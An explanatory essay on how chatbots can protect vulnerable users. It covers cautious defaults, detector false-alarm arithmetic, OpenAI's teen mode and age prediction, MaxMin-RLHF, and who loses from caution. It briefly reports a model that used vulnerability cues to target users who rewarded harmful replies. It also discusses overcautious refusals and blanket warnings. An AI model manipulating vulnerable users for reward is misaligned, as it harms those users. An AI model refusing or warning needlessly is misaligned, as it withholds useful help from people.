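A cautious default covers vulnerable users without anyone having to identify them or collect personal data. It reaches the teenager who lied about her age and the man who never mentions his eating disorder. Some cautious replies would also take very little away from most other users. In an example OpenAI gave in October 2025, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, then adds that it can't replace what other people give them.

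The main objection to treating all users more cautiously is that it is paternalistic. Adults who want blunt diet advice or an affectionate fictional character would get a more guarded response because of a danger that other people face. In a survey in the United States and Britain cited in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience using chatbots for companionship. But even among 25- to 34-year-olds, the age group with the highest rate, fewer than 10% felt an emotional bond with an AI. A rule that made every chatbot less affectionate would therefore mostly affect people who had no such bond.

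Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many users are vulnerable. If p is their share, and costs and benefits simply add up, a cautious default does more good than harm when:

average benefit to a vulnerable user ÷ average cost to any other user > (1 − p) ÷ p

If 10% of users are vulnerable, the benefit to each of them has to be at least 9 times the burden on each other user. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If only that share is vulnerable, the benefit has to be at least 666 times the burden. Adding a line about a helpline could meet that threshold, because it takes other users a second to read and might occasionally save a life, but refusing to discuss death with anyone probably wouldn't.

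### Adapting to signs of vulnerability

The same message can call for different replies depending on who sends it. OpenAI gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A novelist who sent this message to try out a character would want the chatbot to play along, but someone with mania needs to hear that driving without sleep is dangerous. If the chatbot could tell which user it was talking to, it could warn the person with mania without annoying the novelist.

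That requires a detector, and even a good detector produces many false alarms when the problem is rare:

share of alarms that are correct = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here s is the share of vulnerable users the detector flags and f is the share of other users it flags by mistake. Suppose it is right 95% of the time for both groups, so that s is 95% and f is 5%. The table shows what would happen on two products with a million users each:

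| | General assistant, 0.15% vulnerable | Companion app, 10% vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users flagged | 1,425 | 95,000 |
| Vulnerable users missed | 75 | 5,000 |
| Other users flagged | 49,925 | 45,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 2.8% | 68% |
| False alarms for each correct one | 35 | 0.5 |

A user who isn't vulnerable has the same 5% chance of being wrongly flagged on either product. But on the assistant, the detector inconveniences 35 such users for each vulnerable person it finds, while on the companion app it inconveniences one for every two it finds. For half of the assistant's alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.14% of users who aren't vulnerable.

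Caution is still much easier to justify if the chatbot is cautious only with the people the detector flags, rather than with everyone. On the assistant, the benefit then has to be 35 times the downside instead of 666 times. On the companion app, it has to be only half the downside.

A developer can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. After one alarm, the chatbot might ask how the person is feeling, which does little harm if the alarm is false. If a second, independent signal of the same accuracy also flagged the person, the chance that they were vulnerable would rise from 2.8% to 35%, which might justify a more intrusive step. But signals from the same conversation are rarely independent, so the actual increase would be smaller.

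Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. The website Educated Guesswork distinguishes random errors from deterministic ones, which tend to recur. If a company ran the detector every week and its errors were random, 93% of the users who weren't vulnerable would get at least one false alarm within a year. If its errors were deterministic, the same 5% would get one every week. A horror writer who was well, for example, might be flagged every time.

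The objection about surveillance would remain even if the detector were perfect, because the company would still be searching private conversations for signs of illness. People who expect the word "suicide" to set off an alert may avoid it, so the detector would miss them and they would lose a place to talk. Telling the chatbot who is vulnerable is also risky, since Williams and colleagues' model used such cues to single out people who rewarded harmful replies. It would be safer to keep the detector's results out of any training on user ratings.

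Chatbots already adapt somewhat to what users tell them, but Kempermann and colleagues found that this offset only part of the loss in safety for highly vulnerable people. The researchers published their dataset as a starting point for tests of "user welfare safety", or how safe advice is for the particular person who acts on it. But their scale measures only safety, so a developer could probably raise a chatbot's score by adding warnings to every answer. A test of how chatbots adapt should also measure how useful the answers are to people at low risk, and how often the chatbot treats them as fragile.

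### How OpenAI responds to distress

OpenAI applies some safeguards equally to everyone and adjusts others to the user. Since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give anyone instructions for self-harm. Separate classifiers block replies that break its rules, and these are stricter for minors and for logged-out users, about whom OpenAI knows least.

By October 2025 OpenAI was also routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This is a sensible use of an imperfect detector, because a false alarm only moves the user to a different model. OpenAI hasn't published a separate estimate of routing's effect. It attributed the 65% fall in poor replies about suicide and self-harm to its improved model and additional safeguards together.

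In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that violated the safeguards many messages later.

Bringing in another person is a more drastic step. OpenAI sends conversations to human reviewers when it detects plans to harm others, and may tell the police about an imminent threat. At that time it did not report self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It was exploring one-click messages to friends or relatives, and a way for users to choose someone ChatGPT could contact in a severe case. Letting adults consent in advance, while they are well, answers much of the objection about paternalism, though the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

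### A separate mode for minors

Age is a better basis for a separate mode than distress. It doesn't change from one week to the next, most people accept that children need extra protection, and adults can keep the ordinary product. A mode based on age also protects children whose conversations show no sign of trouble.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a mode for users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom the company estimates to be under 18. In this mode, ChatGPT is supposed to avoid romantic talk, avoid making users emotionally dependent on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. They also receive alerts in some high-risk situations, which since the launch have included some related to eating disorders.

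All of this depends on knowing who is a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates a user's age from signals such as the age of the account, when the user is active and the age they gave. If OpenAI is unsure, it applies the teenage protections. According to the help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system also considers general topics of conversation, and misclassified adults can correct the mistake with a selfie or an identity document.

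OpenAI admits that its predictions are "not perfect" but gives no error rate on either page. The only published figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. According to the report, the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, which would give them the adult version.

There is no matching figure for adults whom the system mistakes for minors, so outsiders can't work out how many of the users it flags as minors really are. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage mode who felt that proving their age would invade their privacy. OpenAI says that Persona, the company that checks ages, deletes selfies and documents within seven days and never passes them on. These assurances don't address the objection in Biometric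 Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* that the system gathers more and more data about how people behave. OpenAI stops predicting the age of anyone who verifies it, so users can avoid the prediction by submitting a selfie or document, which some adults also find intrusive.

The teenage mode may also fail. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals testers thought it should have made. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage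 mode, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged this.

OpenAI disputes these results. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company saying that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. That could explain the missing alerts, but it explains the missed referrals less well, because referrals don't depend on a parent's account. The institute also says it checked that its accounts were in the new mode. The accounts that never switched are harder to interpret, because OpenAI's system relies on patterns of use over time, and even many days of test prompts may not resemble a real teenager's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders, so the group had no obvious financial reason to be harsh.

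An age limit also means that an account leaves the teenage mode as soon as OpenAI's records show that the user has turned 18, even though a girl with an eating disorder is as vulnerable as she was the day before. If the system wrongly moves a younger teenager to an adult account, only the teenager can correct the mistake, and one who prefers the adult version has no reason to. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that parents can't verify a child's age on the child's behalf.

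### Training for the group that does worst

A developer can also change the goal of training. Ordinary preference training roughly maximises the average score across all annotators, so a small group has little influence. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose maximising the score of whichever group is worst off:

ordinary training: max over π of [ Σ_u share_u × R_u(π) − β × KL(π, π₀) ]

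MaxMin-RLHF: max over π of [ min_u R_u(π) − β × KL(π, π₀) ]

Here π is the chatbot and R_u(π) is the average score its replies get from a reward model trained on the preferences of group u. KL measures how much the chatbot differs from the original model, π₀, and β sets the penalty for that difference.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward model must misrepresent a group whose preferences stand out from everyone else's. The smallest possible error is proportional to 1 minus the group's share of annotators, so raising that share from 1% to 30% lowers the minimum error only from 99% to 70% of its maximum. In an experiment with film reviews, most annotators wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. A small model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not meet the minority's preference for short text. They report that their method did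 better than existing ones on both that model and a larger one.

An invented example shows what the new goal does:

| Reply | Score from most users | Score from vulnerable users | Average if 1% are vulnerable | Lowest group's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating | 8 | 1 | 7.93 | 1 |
| Challenging | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6 |

Ordinary training favours the validating reply, whereas MaxMin-RLHF favours the challenging one. With the challenging reply, ninety-nine people lose two points each and one person gains five. If a chatbot can't tell its users apart, giving everyone the challenging reply is another form of the cautious default, and the objection about paternalism also applies. If the chatbot could recognise the vulnerable user, it could give each person the better reply.

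Nobody has to label the groups for this method, because an algorithm estimates which annotators belong together, fits a reward model to each group, and repeats the two steps. But the method can raise the lowest score only among the groups it finds. If no teenagers judged the replies, it has no score for teenagers as a group. If ten of a thousand annotators are lonely, the algorithm may group people by a more common trait, such as a taste for short answers, instead of by loneliness.

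Comparing the groups' scores is also difficult. Adding five points to all of one group's scores wouldn't change which replies it prefers, but it could change which group counts as worst off. The developer has to choose a common scale because the preference data don't determine one. The method also protects what people prefer, so if vulnerable annotators like validation, the model will learn to give them more of it.

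### Who would lose most from caution?

A 2026 article in Nature Human Behaviour, *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, warns that people with money and friends may use chatbots in addition to human company, while poorer and more isolated people use them as a replacement. Arslanagic-Wakefield warns of a similar divide in *Artificial intelligence could turn human contact into a prerogative of the wealthy*. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to offering chatbots to lonely older people as a substitute for social contact. He believes they provide only an illusion of connection and could leave people more isolated, according to Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*. Muldoon and Parke (2025) add in *Cruel companionship* that some companies sell AI companions as a source of connection but design them to deepen dependence.

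Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who turned to AI companions for emotional support, though they may have been unhappy before they started using them.

The opposing argument is that isolated people have the most to gain from AI companions. *Social Snacks* (Ye, 2026) describes a man called Trevor who jokes that $20 a month is a good price for a "diet girlfriend". He created her because he didn't have the relationship he wanted, so giving her up wouldn't bring him a human partner. *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments, found that some of the most thoughtful defenders of AI companions described being in relationships they couldn't safely leave, being excluded all their lives as neurodivergent people, or being isolated after migrating.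 The study couldn't verify these accounts, and people who comment in defence of a product are unlikely to be typical users.

Both arguments can be right, because they compare the chatbot with different alternatives. Suppose, using invented figures, that an isolated person's well-being is 2 out of 10 with no company, 3 with a chatbot and 6 with a regular human visitor. Someone who has nobody gains one point from a chatbot, but someone whose local council stops sending a visitor because they have a chatbot loses three. Overall, introducing chatbots does more harm than good if more than a quarter of the people affected lose a visitor.

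When a chatbot identifies someone as vulnerable, it would usually be better for it to keep talking, stop endorsing harmful beliefs and help the person find human company. Ending the conversation or becoming cold would do the most harm to people who have nobody else to talk to.

### When the developer and the seller are different companies

A chatbot's safeguards don't necessarily come with the model it runs on. The Youth AI Safety Institute points out that ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and features, not a separate model. OpenAI describes its age prediction as part of ChatGPT's consumer plans. A company that builds a companion app on an OpenAI model can't assume it gets the teen protections or the age prediction.

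A reasonable rule is to give each task to the company with the knowledge and the power to do it:

| Task | Company best placed to do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing instructions for self-harm | Developer | The rule is the same for every audience |
| Training on the preferences of small groups | Developer | Most sellers have too little data |
| Learning users' ages and circumstances | Seller | It has the accounts and chooses the advertising |
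| Setting the threshold for alarms | Seller | The right level depends on how many users are vulnerable |
| Testing the finished product | Seller | Its persona and instructions change the replies |
| Stopping an unsafe product | Both | The developer can cut off access, and the seller can withdraw the product |

Setting the threshold for flagging a user as vulnerable is the easiest task to get wrong. The developer of a general assistant will want few false alarms and will accept missing some vulnerable users. On a companion app, where many more users are vulnerable, the same threshold would miss many more people. The app's seller knows its audience better than the developer does, but it earns money from continued use, so it has a reason to set the threshold too high.

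Each company also has information the other needs. A developer could require sellers to report who uses their products, how heavily they use them and what goes wrong. Before choosing a model, sellers could ask for its failure rates with different groups. These arrangements work only while the developer can withdraw access. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the seller can still protect its users but the developer cannot.
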